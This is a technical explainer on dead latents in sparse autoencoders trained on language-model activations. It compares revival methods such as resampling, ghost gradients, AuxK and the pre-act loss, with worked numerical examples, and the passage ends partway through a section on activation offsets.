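# Dead latents in wide sparse autoencoders, and auxiliary losses such as AuxK that revive them

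## Sparse autoencoders and latents that never fire

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a series of activations, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, one list per layer. Single numbers in these lists rarely correspond to anything recognisable. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts lie along overlapping directions that don't line up with individual coordinates. An SAE is meant to recover those directions. It holds a large dictionary of them and rebuilds each activation from the few that apply. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude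 3 Sonnet and found a dictionary entry that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images.

Each entry in a sparse autoencoder's hidden vector is a latent, which fires on a token when its value is above zero. In wide dictionaries, those with very many latents, a large share may never fire. These dead latents add nothing to any reconstruction, and ordinary training does not revive them because their weights receive no gradient (the signal an optimiser uses to adjust weights and lower the loss). The best-known remedy is AuxK, an extra loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. Such a term may have side effects. Keeping it weak is an obvious precaution, but how much this helps is still largely an open question.

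### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write $x$ for the activation on one token, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $n$ for the width of the SAE, its number of latents. The SAE computes

$$p = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(p), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder computes a pre-activation $p_i$ for each latent $i$. Row $i$ of the $n \times d$ matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, written $w_i$, is the direction that latent $i$ detects. The vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$ (with $d$ entries) and $b_{\text{enc}}$ (with $n$) are learned biases. The activation function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $p$ to zero, which leaves the sparse code $z$. Column $i$ of the $d \times n$ matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $v_i$, is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction. The decoder multiplies each nonzero $z_i$ by $v_i$, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$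 is the sum of these products plus $b_{\text{pre}}$. Some versions omit $b_{\text{enc}}$ or don't subtract $b_{\text{pre}}$.

Training minimises a loss, averaged over many tokens, of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

Here $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ is the squared length of the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$. $S(z)$ penalises codes with too much activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is any extra loss, such as AuxK, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Many SAEs have no extra loss. The four designs in common use differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$.

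The original design uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, together with an L1 penalty, $S(z) = \sum_i z_i$. Each unit of activation adds $\lambda$ to the loss, so training shuts off a latent wherever it improves the reconstruction by less than the penalty it adds. Because the penalty depends on the size of the activations as well as their number, the remaining activations come out too small. Training can also lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, since halving a latent's encoder weights and bias while doubling its decoder column $v_i$ halves its penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. One fix is to rescale every decoder column to length one after each training step. Templeton and colleagues instead weighted each $z_i$ in the penalty by the length of $v_i$.

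TopK does not use the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so whoever trains the SAE chooses the number of active latents directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied this older rule to language models at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their code also applies a ReLU, but this made no visible difference to training, since the $k$ largest pre-activations are almost always positive at sensible values of $k$. TopK gives every token exactly $k$ latents, however much or little there is to describe, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably suboptimal.

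*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes that by pooling the pre-activations of all $B$ tokens in a training batch and keeping the $Bk$ largest. Tokens still use $k$ latents on average, but the number varies from token to token. In one of the paper's SAEs, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. Selecting across the batch also makes a token's code depend on the other tokens in it. To avoid this dependence at inference, the paper uses a fixed threshold, which is the smallest positive value kept in each batch, averaged over batches. SAE papers still use BatchTopK in this form, for example *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

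In a JumpReLU SAE, every latent has its own learned threshold $\theta_i > 0$. The latent's value is $p_i$ when $p_i$ exceeds $\theta_i$ and zero otherwise. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) combines this activation with a penalty on the L0 norm, the number of active latents. This count changes in jumps, so it has no useful derivative. The paper substitutes an artificial derivative for the threshold (a straight-through estimator), which is non-zero only when $p_i$ falls inside a narrow window around $\theta_i$, and shows that on average this estimates the true gradient of the expected loss. The L0 penalty gives no gradient to the other weights, which train on reconstruction alone.

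### Why a silent latent gets no gradient

The reconstruction is a sum, $\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_j z_j v_j$, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the squared error for latent $i$ in two lines:

$$\frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial v_i} = -2\,z_i\,e, \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(e \cdot v_i)\;\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial p_i}\;(x - b_{\text{pre}}).$$

If the latent does not fire on this token, $z_i = 0$, and the decoder gradient is zero. The encoder gradient contains the factor $\partial z_i / \partial p_i$, which is 1 when the latent fires and 0 when it does not, because a small change to a pre-activation that the activation function has zeroed leaves the output at zero. The gradients of the encoder bias $b_{\text{enc},i}$ and the L1 penalty contain the same factor. A training step averages these gradients over the batch, so a latent that fires on none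 of the batch's tokens receives zero gradient.

The factor $e \cdot v_i$ measures how well the latent's decoder direction matches what the SAE currently fails to reconstruct. Even if a dead latent pointed exactly at the missing part, making this factor large, its gradient would still be zero because the activation function blocks the signal at every step. JumpReLU adds a small exception, since a latent's threshold can still move when the pre-activation comes within the window around it. A latent whose pre-activations never come that close gets no threshold gradient either.

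Death is not strictly permanent. The argument covers only the latent's own weights, and changes to the shared bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ and the weights of live latents can indirectly revive a silent latent. Which of these changes can revive it depends on why it is silent. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) separates two cases. In "dead-by-ReLU", the pre-activation is negative on every input, so ReLU removes it before selection. In "dead-by-TopK", the pre-activation is positive on at least some inputs but never among the $k$ largest.

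Suppose a TopK SAE with $k = 32$ also applies ReLU. Latent A has pre-activations between $-5$ and $-1$ on all tokens, and latent B reaches 0.4 on tokens about chess, where the 32nd largest pre-activation is 0.9. Neither ever fires. If the live latents' pre-activations on chess tokens shrank enough, B would fire with no change to its own weights. A would fire only if its own pre-activation rose above zero, regardless of the other latents or the value of $k$. A dead-latent count includes both without distinguishing them. Latents like B also occur in BatchTopK, when their positive pre-activations are too small to be selected across the batch, and in JumpReLU, when their positive pre-activations stay below their thresholds.

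### What counts as dead

Nobody can test a latent on every possible text, so in practice "dead" means not firing over some finite window, and the window varies considerably between papers. Templeton and colleagues checked at the end of training, on a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues adopted the same 10 million tokens and also applied that threshold during training, to decide which latents AuxK should act on. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, count training steps since the latent last fired. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) uses the preceding epoch, one full pass through the training data, so the window's length depends on dataset size. Simon and colleagues call a latent dead if it never fires on a whole evaluation set, and illustrate their theory with 100,000 samples.

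A window measured in steps is hard to interpret without the batch size. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens for most of their experiments, so 10 million tokens took about 76 steps. With the 4,096-token batches that Bussmann and colleagues used, 10 million tokens take about 2,440 steps.

The choice of window can reverse the verdict on a rare latent. Consider one that fires on average once in 5 million tokens, at random. The chance that it stays silent through a window of $W$ tokens is about $e^{-W/5{,}000{,}000}$:

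| Window | Expected firings | Chance that the latent looks dead |
|---|---|---|
| One batch of 4,096 tokens | 0.0008 | 99.9% |
| One batch of 131,072 tokens | 0.03 | 97% |
| 1 million tokens | 0.2 | 82% |
| 10 million tokens | 2 | 14% |

So a dictionary of a million such latents would have roughly 820,000 dead on a 1-million-token test and 135,000 dead on a 10-million-token test, with the same weights. In real text, firings are more clustered than the formula assumes. A latent for an obscure chemical may fire twenty times in one document and then not again for a very long stretch of text, which makes long gaps more likely than the formula predicts for the same average rate.

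We should expect rare latents like this in a wide dictionary. The largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues had 33,554,432 latents, with fewer than 300 active per token on average. If all of them had been alive, the average latent would have fired less than once in 110,000 tokens, and firing rates vary widely around the average. A fixed window is therefore a stricter test in a wider dictionary, and some of the latents it counts as dead may be working properly but fire rarely.

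Over the 40 billion tokens on which Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, the latent that fires once per 5 million tokens would fire about 8,000 times, and around 1,100 of the gaps between firings would exceed the 10-million-token window. It would therefore count as dead repeatedly throughout training and receive AuxK gradient each time. Gao and colleagues remark that one firing per 10 million tokens is "in some sense the minimum density" in their SAEs for this reason, though a small weight on the AuxK term may allow rarer latents to exist.

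### The scale of the problem

Templeton and colleagues drew wide attention to dead latents in May 2024, when they reported results from SAEs trained at three widths on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2% of latents were dead at 1 million, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. The 34-million SAE had about 12 million live latents and the 4-million one about 2.7 million, so an eightfold increase in width produced a little over four times as many live latents. They expected that improvements to the training procedure might reduce the number of dead latents.

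Gao and colleagues reported such an improvement within weeks. Their largest SAE, trained on GPT-4 activations, had 16 million latents, of which only 7% were dead. That left roughly 15 million alive, more than in the 34-million-latent SAE. In their tests on smaller SAEs without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead. The comparison between the two laboratories is suggestive at best, because the language models and the activation rules (ReLU with L1 against TopK) differed. Gao and colleagues changed the initialisation of the encoder as well as adding AuxK, so the 7% cannot be credited to AuxK alone.

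Auxiliary losses do not prevent dead latents on every network. Simon and colleagues used identical SAE settings, including the auxiliary losses, on GPT-2 and on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structure. They found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, and they attribute the difference to large constant offsets in the activations.

### What dead latents cost

Dead latents most plainly reduce the dictionary's capacity. As Simon and colleagues point out, a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% dead can represent at most 9,600 concepts. The live latents then have to represent the remaining concepts as well, and a latent that represents several concepts brings back the superposition that the SAE was supposed to undo. Gao and colleagues also describe reconstruction error as substantially worse when most latents die.

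Dead latents also waste compute. Training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of steps, and a dead latent uses nearly as much as a live one because a TopK SAE has to compute all $n$ pre-activations on every token to find the $k$ largest. The other operations can skip the zeros. Gao and colleagues wrote special code to do this, after which the encoder's forward pass made up much of the remaining compute and the pre-activations much of the memory. In an SAE with 65% dead latents, about two thirds of that encoder work goes to latents whose output is always zero. Deleting them after training reduces the compute needed to run the SAE without changing any reconstruction on the text used for the test, but it doesn't recover the compute used in training or add the missing directions.

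### Measuring reconstruction

Whether a revival method helps or harms is partly a question of reconstruction, for which three measures are standard. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ over tokens. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so an MSE from one model means nothing next to an MSE from another. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) removes the scale by dividing by the error of a trivial guess, the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

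$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always predicting the mean. Many papers report the same quantity as normalised MSE. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance, so their FVU was at most 0.35.

Downstream loss measures how much the reconstruction error harms the language model's predictions. The experimenter runs the model with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and records how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. The result can look very good or rather poor depending on the baseline. With the 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to replacing the activations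 with zeros. Downstream loss and MSE can also rank SAEs differently. On the small language model Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues got lower reconstruction error from BatchTopK than from JumpReLU at every sparsity they tried, but lower downstream loss only at the sparsest setting.

An SAE can have a low reconstruction error without learning a good dictionary, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed. They built artificial activations from 50 known directions, with 11 active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 latents at a time. Its MSE was 2.73, while an SAE they assembled by hand from the 50 true directions, under the same limit, had an MSE of 4.88. The trained SAE achieved the lower error by blending correlated directions into single latents. So even if reviving dead latents lowers the error, researchers still need to check what the revived latents respond to.

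## How resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK revive dead latents

Ordinary training never changes a dead latent's own weights. Resampling revives the latent by overwriting those weights directly, while ghost gradients and AuxK add a term to the loss that gives the latent a gradient even though it doesn't activate.

A small example can illustrate all three methods. Suppose activations have two dimensions, every bias is zero, and a single live latent has $(1,0)$ as both its encoder row and its decoder column. On a token with $x=(3,1)$, this latent takes the value 3 and reconstructs $(3,0)$, leaving an error $e=(0,1)$ with squared length 1. The SAE also has a dead latent, and the reconstruction would improve if that latent learned to reconstruct the second coordinate.

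### Resampling

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained ReLU SAEs on a one-layer language model at Anthropic. Each run took 1 million steps, with 8,192 activations per step. Their resampling procedure goes as follows:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps (about 102 million activations).
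2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random set of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw one input with these probabilities, scale it to length one and make it the latent's new decoder column.
5. Use the same direction for the encoder row, at 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder rows. Set the latent's encoder bias to zero.
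6. Reset the optimiser's stored values for every weight and bias that has changed.

Squaring the loss makes an input with three times the loss nine times as likely to be chosen, so the new latents are concentrated on the inputs that the SAE handles worst. The short encoder row and zero bias make a new latent fire only weakly, on inputs similar to the one it was initialized from, which limits its interference with the rest of the SAE. All four rounds happen in the first tenth of training, so latents that die later are not resampled.

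The last step is to reset the running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimiser. Adam averages each weight's gradients and squared gradients, and uses these averages to set the size of the next update. AI Safety Foundation's *Adam Optimizer with a reset method* explains that the averages are wrong once someone has edited the weights by hand. How much this matters depends on how long the latent was silent before it was resampled. At Adam's common setting, the average of squared gradients keeps 99.9% of its value on each silent training step. After 100 silent steps about 90% remains, which would make the new latent's first updates too small if the old gradients were large. After 12,500 silent steps almost nothing remains.

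The procedure copies the input rather than the error. If it picks the token $(3,1)$ for the dead latent in the example, the new decoder column is about $(0.95, 0.32)$, which points mostly along the coordinate that the live latent already rebuilds. The live encoder row has length 1, so the new one has length 0.2. The new latent fires with the value 0.63 and adds $(0.6, 0.2)$, which changes the reconstruction to $(3.6, 0.2)$ but leaves the squared error at 1. On another token with $x=(3,0)$, which the SAE used to rebuild perfectly, the new latent adds a squared error of 0.32. Ordinary gradients can turn the latent towards the missing coordinate only now that it fires.

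If the encoder row had been full length, the reconstruction of $(3,1)$ would have been $(6,1)$ and the squared error would have risen to 9. Resampling replaces many latents in the same step, so small disturbances can add up. Bricken and colleagues reported that their procedure still caused spikes in the loss, and that resampling too often made training diverge.

### Ghost gradients

Jermyn and Templeton (2024), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024, replaced these occasional jumps with a continuous signal. On every training step they run the SAE a second time using only its dead latents, which here means latents that have not fired for 2 million tokens. In this second pass an exponential function takes the place of ReLU. Writing $D$ for the set of dead latents, the extra loss is

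$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} = c\,\Big\|\,e - \gamma \sum_{i \in D} \exp(p_i)\,v_i\,\Big\|_2^2 .$$

The factor $\gamma$ scales the dead latents' combined output to half the length of $e$. The factor $c$ then makes the whole term as large as the ordinary reconstruction loss.

The exponential and its slope are always positive, so a latent with a negative pre-activation still has some output and a usable gradient. Its output can grow only if its pre-activation rises. The output is also shorter than the error it has to match, so Jermyn and Templeton expected the gradient to raise the pre-activations in most cases until the latents fire.

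Suppose the dead latent has encoder row $(-0.3, 0.4)$ and decoder column $(0.6, 0.8)$. Its pre-activation on $x=(3,1)$ is $-0.9+0.4=-0.5$, and $\exp(-0.5)$ is about 0.61. Scaling the output to length 0.5 gives $(0.3, 0.4)$. Its squared distance from $e=(0,1)$ is $0.09+0.36=0.45$, so $c$ is $1/0.45$. The gradient on the pre-activation is about $-0.67$, so gradient descent raises the pre-activation.

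The optimiser treats both factors as constants when it computes gradients. If gradients flowed through $\gamma$, raising the pre-activation of a lone dead latent would change nothing, because the scaling would return the output to length 0.5. If gradients flowed through the reconstruction loss inside $c$, the ghost term would add a second copy of the main loss's gradient to the live latents.

The gradient tends to push pre-activations up, but not always. For a lone dead latent with a decoder column of length one, it raises the pre-activation only if the cosine between that column and $e$ is above one half (in the example it is 0.8). With many dead latents, the sum of the pushes on their pre-activations is upward only if their combined output meets the same condition. Decoder columns that start in random directions in a high-dimensional space will seldom meet it at first, so they have to turn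 towards the error before the pre-activations rise.

Ghost gradients roughly double the compute that an SAE needs, and they are easy to implement incorrectly. After publishing *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) learned that the code applied ReLU before the exponential. ReLU turns every negative pre-activation into 0, which the exponential then turns into 1. The decoder column still gets a gradient, but the encoder row gets none, so the term cannot push the latent towards firing. Bloom's SAEs were still quite good. *A note on ghost grads* reports a different mistake in a couple of independent implementations, which added the decoder bias to the dead latents' output. The live reconstruction $\hat{x}$ already contains that bias, so adding it again trains the dead latents to cancel it, in addition to whatever they learn about the error.

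Anthropic later put a notice on the original post to say that its views on ghost gradients had changed.

### AuxK as an algorithm

Gao and colleagues describe AuxK as similar to ghost gradients. It keeps the idea of training dead latents on the error, but drops the exponential and the two scaling factors, and it uses only some of the dead latents on each token. One training step runs as follows:

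1. Flag every latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens.
2. Run the SAE as usual, keep all $n$ pre-activations, and compute the error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. On each token, take the $k_{\text{aux}}$ flagged latents with the largest pre-activations.
4. Decode these latents alone, with the ordinary decoder columns and without the bias, to get $\hat{e}$.
5. Add $\alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2$ to the loss and update the weights.

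A flagged latent that fires in step 2 loses its flag, and from then on the ordinary loss trains it.

Gao and colleagues set $k_{\text{aux}}$ to a power of two near $d/2$. For GPT-2 small, where $d$ is 768, they used 512. They typically set the coefficient $\alpha$ to $1/32$, and found that training was generally not very sensitive to $k_{\text{aux}}$ or $\alpha$. They normalised the auxiliary loss separately on each token because the size of the error changes during training.

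AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute, far less than ghost gradients, because it reuses the encoder's pre-activations and decodes only $k_{\text{aux}}$ latents per token. At large scale, the auxiliary loss was rarely NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation), and Gao and colleagues replaced it with zero in those cases to stop one bad value from ruining the run.

Step 3 limits the training signal to the selected dead latents. With a million dead latents and $k_{\text{aux}}=512$, a batch of 131,072 tokens produces about 67 million selections, or 67 per dead latent on average. But the latents with the largest pre-activations are selected, so some may be selected thousands of times while others are never selected and get no training signal from that batch.

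*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) applies AuxK to transcoders, which predict a network's later computations from its earlier activations instead of rebuilding their own input. In both the main and the auxiliary selection, latents at all layers compete for the same places. The auxiliary loss is calculated from each layer's own error and summed over layers. When fewer than $k_{\text{aux}}$ latents are dead, *FineScope* (2025) multiplies the auxiliary loss by the number of dead latents divided by $k_{\text{aux}}$.

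A paper may call its method by another method's name. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) reports results for "Ghost Grad", but the loss it defines is AuxK, which is the squared difference between the error and a reconstruction from the top dead latents, with a weight of $1/32$.

### A worked revival step

Return to $x=(3,1)$ and $e=(0,1)$, in a TopK SAE with $k=1$. The dead latent now has encoder row $w=(0.1, 0.2)$ and decoder column $v=(0.6, 0.8)$. Its pre-activation is $0.3+0.2=0.5$, which is positive but loses to the live latent's 3. AuxK decodes it anyway:

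$$\hat{e} = 0.5\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (0.3,\,0.4), \qquad \|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2 = (-0.3)^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.45.$$

Writing $a$ for the latent's activation in the auxiliary pass, which here is 0.5, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}}{\partial a} = -2\,(e-\hat{e})\cdot v = -2\,(-0.18+0.48) = -0.6.$$

It is negative, so gradient descent raises the activation. (These figures leave out the normalisation and the factor $\alpha$, which would divide the gradient by 32.)

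The decoder column moves in the direction of $e-\hat{e}=(-0.3, 0.6)$, which turns it towards the missing coordinate. The pre-activation is $w\cdot x$, so the gradient on the encoder row $w$ is $-0.6\,x=(-1.8,-0.6)$, and descent moves the row along $x=(3,1)$. Most of that movement is along the first coordinate, where nothing is missing. On its own, this step also makes the latent respond more strongly to the token $(3,0)$, which has no error to repair.

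A second token corrects this. On $x=(3,0)$ the error is zero, but the dead latent has a pre-activation of 0.3, so any output it gives in the auxiliary pass is a mistake and the gradient lowers it:

| Token | Error | Pre-activation | Gradient on activation | Encoder row moves along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | 0.5 | $-0.6$ | $(1.8,\,0.6)$ |
| $(3,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | 0.3 | $+0.6$ | $(-1.8,\,0)$ |
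| Both together | | | | $(0,\,0.6)$ |

The movements along the first coordinate cancel exactly only because of the numbers in this example. In general, each token can move the encoder row only along its own activation, so the row learns to detect what is missing through the contrast between tokens that have the error and tokens that do not.

AuxK raises a dead latent's pre-activation only up to a limit. For a single dead latent with a decoder column of length one, the gradient above equals $-2(e\cdot v - a)$, which is zero when $a$ reaches $e\cdot v$, or 0.8 here. With $k=1$, the latent would remain dead because the live latent's pre-activation of 3 is still larger. AuxK trains a dead latent to match the missing part of the activation, but the latent revives only when its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest on some token. A larger $k$ makes this easier because it lowers the smallest pre-activation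 that gets selected. In a TopK SAE, the revived latent then replaces another latent on that token, which is one way revival can affect latents that were working.

### Negative pre-activations

With the encoder row from the ghost-gradient example, $(-0.3, 0.4)$, the dead latent has a pre-activation of $-0.5$. If the auxiliary pass applies ReLU, the activation is zero, so $\hat{e}$ is zero and the auxiliary loss is $\|e\|_2^2=1$. Raising the activation would reduce this loss, since the gradient on the activation is $-2\,e\cdot v=-1.6$. But ReLU blocks that gradient from reaching the encoder row, and the decoder column gets no gradient because the activation is zero. AuxK with ReLU therefore does no more to revive this latent than the ordinary loss does.

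Adding a ReLU makes no visible difference to the main TopK selection, but even the largest pre-activations among the dead latents may be negative. In the terms of the previous section, AuxK with ReLU can therefore pass gradients to latents that are dead-by-TopK but not to those that are dead-by-ReLU.

Implementations differ on this point. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, decodes only the positive parts of the dead latents' pre-activations. *Cross-Layer TopK* keeps the raw values, negative ones included, as do Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) uses a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. For the latent in the example the options work out as follows, with a slope of 0.01 chosen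 for illustration and the factor $\alpha$ again left out:

| Activation in the extra pass | Value at $p=-0.5$ | Gradient on pre-activation | Decoder column turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | not at all |
| Leaky ReLU | $-0.005$ | $-0.016$ | very slightly away from $e$ |
| Raw value | $-0.5$ | $-2.6$ | away from $e$ |
| Exponential with ghost scaling | 0.5 | $-0.67$ | towards $e$ |

Raw values push the pre-activation up strongly. However, a latent with a negative activation subtracts its decoder column from the output, so the loss falls if the column points away from the error. If the pre-activation later becomes positive, the column will be pointing the wrong way. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* also found that, with raw signed values, the dead latents' combined output was about 7 to 14 times as large as the error it was meant to match, and the auxiliary term dominated training. The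 leaky version gave the same latents a non-zero gradient without the oversized output.

### Whether the gradient stops at the error

The error $e=x-\hat{x}$ depends on the live latents, so the auxiliary loss $\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2$ can send a gradient to them as well as to the dead ones. To prevent this, the code has to detach $e$, meaning that it treats $e$ as a constant when computing the auxiliary gradient. Li detaches the error, and Dalili and Mahdavi treat it as a frozen target. The formulas in Gao and colleagues' paper and in *Cross-Layer TopK* are compatible with either choice.

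Without detaching, the auxiliary loss equals $\|x-(\hat{x}+\hat{e})\|_2^2$, and it trains live and dead latents together as if both contributed to the reconstruction. In the worked step, the live latent reconstructs the first coordinate perfectly, so the main loss has zero gradient on its activation. But the dead latent's output $\hat{e}$ has a first coordinate of 0.3. The auxiliary gradient on the live latent's activation is therefore $-2\,(e-\hat{e})\cdot(1,0)=+0.6$, and gradient descent lowers that activation to offset an output that the real reconstruction does not include.

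How far this goes depends on $\alpha$. If $\hat{e}$ stayed fixed, the live latent would settle where the two losses balance, at

$$3 - 0.3\,\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

That is 2.991 with the usual $\alpha=1/32$ and 2.85 with $\alpha=1$, so leaving the error undetached makes reconstruction slightly worse at the usual setting and noticeably worse at a high one. This effect is separate from competition for places among the $k$.

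Even with $e$ detached, the auxiliary loss can affect the live latents through $b_{\text{pre}}$, the bias that all latents share. A dead latent's pre-activation is $w\cdot(x-b_{\text{pre}})$, so unless the code also blocks the auxiliary gradient to $b_{\text{pre}}$, the loss can raise that pre-activation by shifting the bias, which changes the pre-activations of all the live latents.

### The pre-activation loss for JumpReLU

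Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2025, train JumpReLU SAEs with a simpler term, which they call the pre-act loss. With $\theta_i$ for the threshold of latent $i$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - p_i)\,\|v_i\|_2 .$$

Their printed formula has the latent's final value in place of $p_i$. Read literally, that would give a silent latent's encoder row no gradient, because by their definition the final value does not depend on the pre-activation below the threshold. The loss could then only lower thresholds and shorten decoder columns. The name of the loss suggests that they meant the pre-activation.

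On that reading, the loss applies to every latent on every token where its pre-activation is below the threshold, without tracking how long the latent has been silent. Its gradient on the pre-activation is the same however far below the threshold the latent is, so it can raise strongly negative pre-activations, which AuxK with ReLU cannot. It also lowers the threshold. Unlike AuxK, it uses neither the error nor any reconstruction, so it carries no information about what the latent should detect. It makes silent latents more likely to fire, and the main loss then has to determine what they detect.

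The pre-act loss also raises the pre-activations of working latents when they don't fire. A latent for chess, for example, doesn't fire on nearly all text. Conerly and colleagues therefore keep the loss's coefficient very small, at $\lambda_P = 3\times10^{-6}$, compared with 10 to 20 for their sparsity penalty. Their rule of thumb is that the pre-act loss should be weaker than other loss terms by a factor equal to the share of tokens on which a typical latent fires. To help prevent dead latents, they also choose the initial encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start of training.

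### A loss for under-used latents

AuxK acts on a latent only after it has not fired for the whole window. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, argues that this is too late. Latents that seldom fire get few gradient updates, which makes them less useful, so they fire even less and eventually die. The paper's aux_zipf_loss keeps the form of AuxK but selects from "dying" latents instead of dead ones.

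Ayonrinde's definition of dying is based on how often latents fire in SAEs that Gao and colleagues released. When those latents are ranked by frequency, a Zipf curve fits most of the range well, with the frequency at rank $r$ roughly proportional to $1/(r+6.8)$, but many of the rarest latents fire less often than the curve predicts. A latent counts as dying if it is among the 25% that fire least often and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts for its rank. The loss decodes the top $k_{\text{aux}}$ dying latents and compares the result with $e$. Ayonrinde uses this loss alongside AuxK.

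This definition includes latents that are far from dead. One of the paper's widest settings has 24,576 latents, with 0.8% of them active at a time. At rank 20,000, the curve predicts that a latent fires about once in 830 tokens, so a latent at that rank counts as dying if it fires less than about once in 1,400. Such a latent could still fire about 7,000 times in 10 million tokens, while under AuxK a latent counts as dead only if it doesn't fire at all in that many tokens.

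Unlike a dead latent, a dying latent may also be active in the main reconstruction on the token where the auxiliary loss selects it. Its output then enters both $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{e}$. Suppose its activation is already optimal for the main loss, so that $e\cdot v=0$. If the auxiliary loss selects only this latent, the auxiliary gradient $-2(e\cdot v-a)$ equals $2a$, which is positive, so the auxiliary loss pushes the activation below its optimal value. An implementation can avoid this by excluding latents that are active on the token.

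### A direct push on dead pre-activations

The Kempner Institute's *Handling Dead Codes in SAEs* describes the simplest variant, which comes from a software library the institute maintains. The code finds the latents that fire on no token in the current batch and sets everything except their pre-activations to zero. It then takes the average, multiplies it by 0.001 and subtracts the result from the loss, so training raises those latents' pre-activations as it lowers the loss. The documentation advises keeping the coefficient small and suggests reducing it to zero once the dictionary's usage has settled.

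This term pushes a latent only on batches in which the latent doesn't fire. Nearly every rare latent looks dead in a window as short as one batch, so the term would push such a latent almost all the time, even if the latent worked perfectly. The pre-act loss of Conerly and colleagues works token by token, so it can push a latent even on a batch in which the latent fires.

Like the pre-act loss, the Kempner term acts on negative pre-activations and doesn't use the reconstruction error. It never decodes the latents it raises, so it gives their decoder columns no gradient. It moves the encoder row along the average activation in the batch, regardless of what the live latents already reconstruct. On the two tokens of the worked example, $(3,1)$ and $(3,0)$, that direction is $(6,1)$, almost entirely along the coordinate that has no error, whereas the AuxK movements added up to $(0, 0.6)$. However,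 AuxK with ReLU doesn't move the latent whose pre-activation is $-0.5$ on the first token, while the Kempner term brings it closer to firing.

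## Why latents die: theory and measurements of activation geometry

Many of an SAE's latents can be dead before training begins. Simon and colleagues ran real activations through SAEs with random weights and counted the latents that never fired. For AlphaFold3, this was 98% of them. These SAEs were untrained, so the cause must lie in the activations and in how random encoder rows respond to them.

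### A constant offset in every pre-activation

The biases start at zero, so a latent's initial pre-activation is $w_i \cdot x$. Writing $\mu$ for the mean activation over all tokens splits it into two parts:

$$p_i = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The shift is the same on every token, and only the signal depends on the input. Suppose one dimension has a value near 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension gets a shift of $+10$, and one with a weight of $-0.01$ gets $-10$. If both encoder rows have length one, each latent's signal has a standard deviation of about 1, so the first latent fires on practically every token and the second on practically none.

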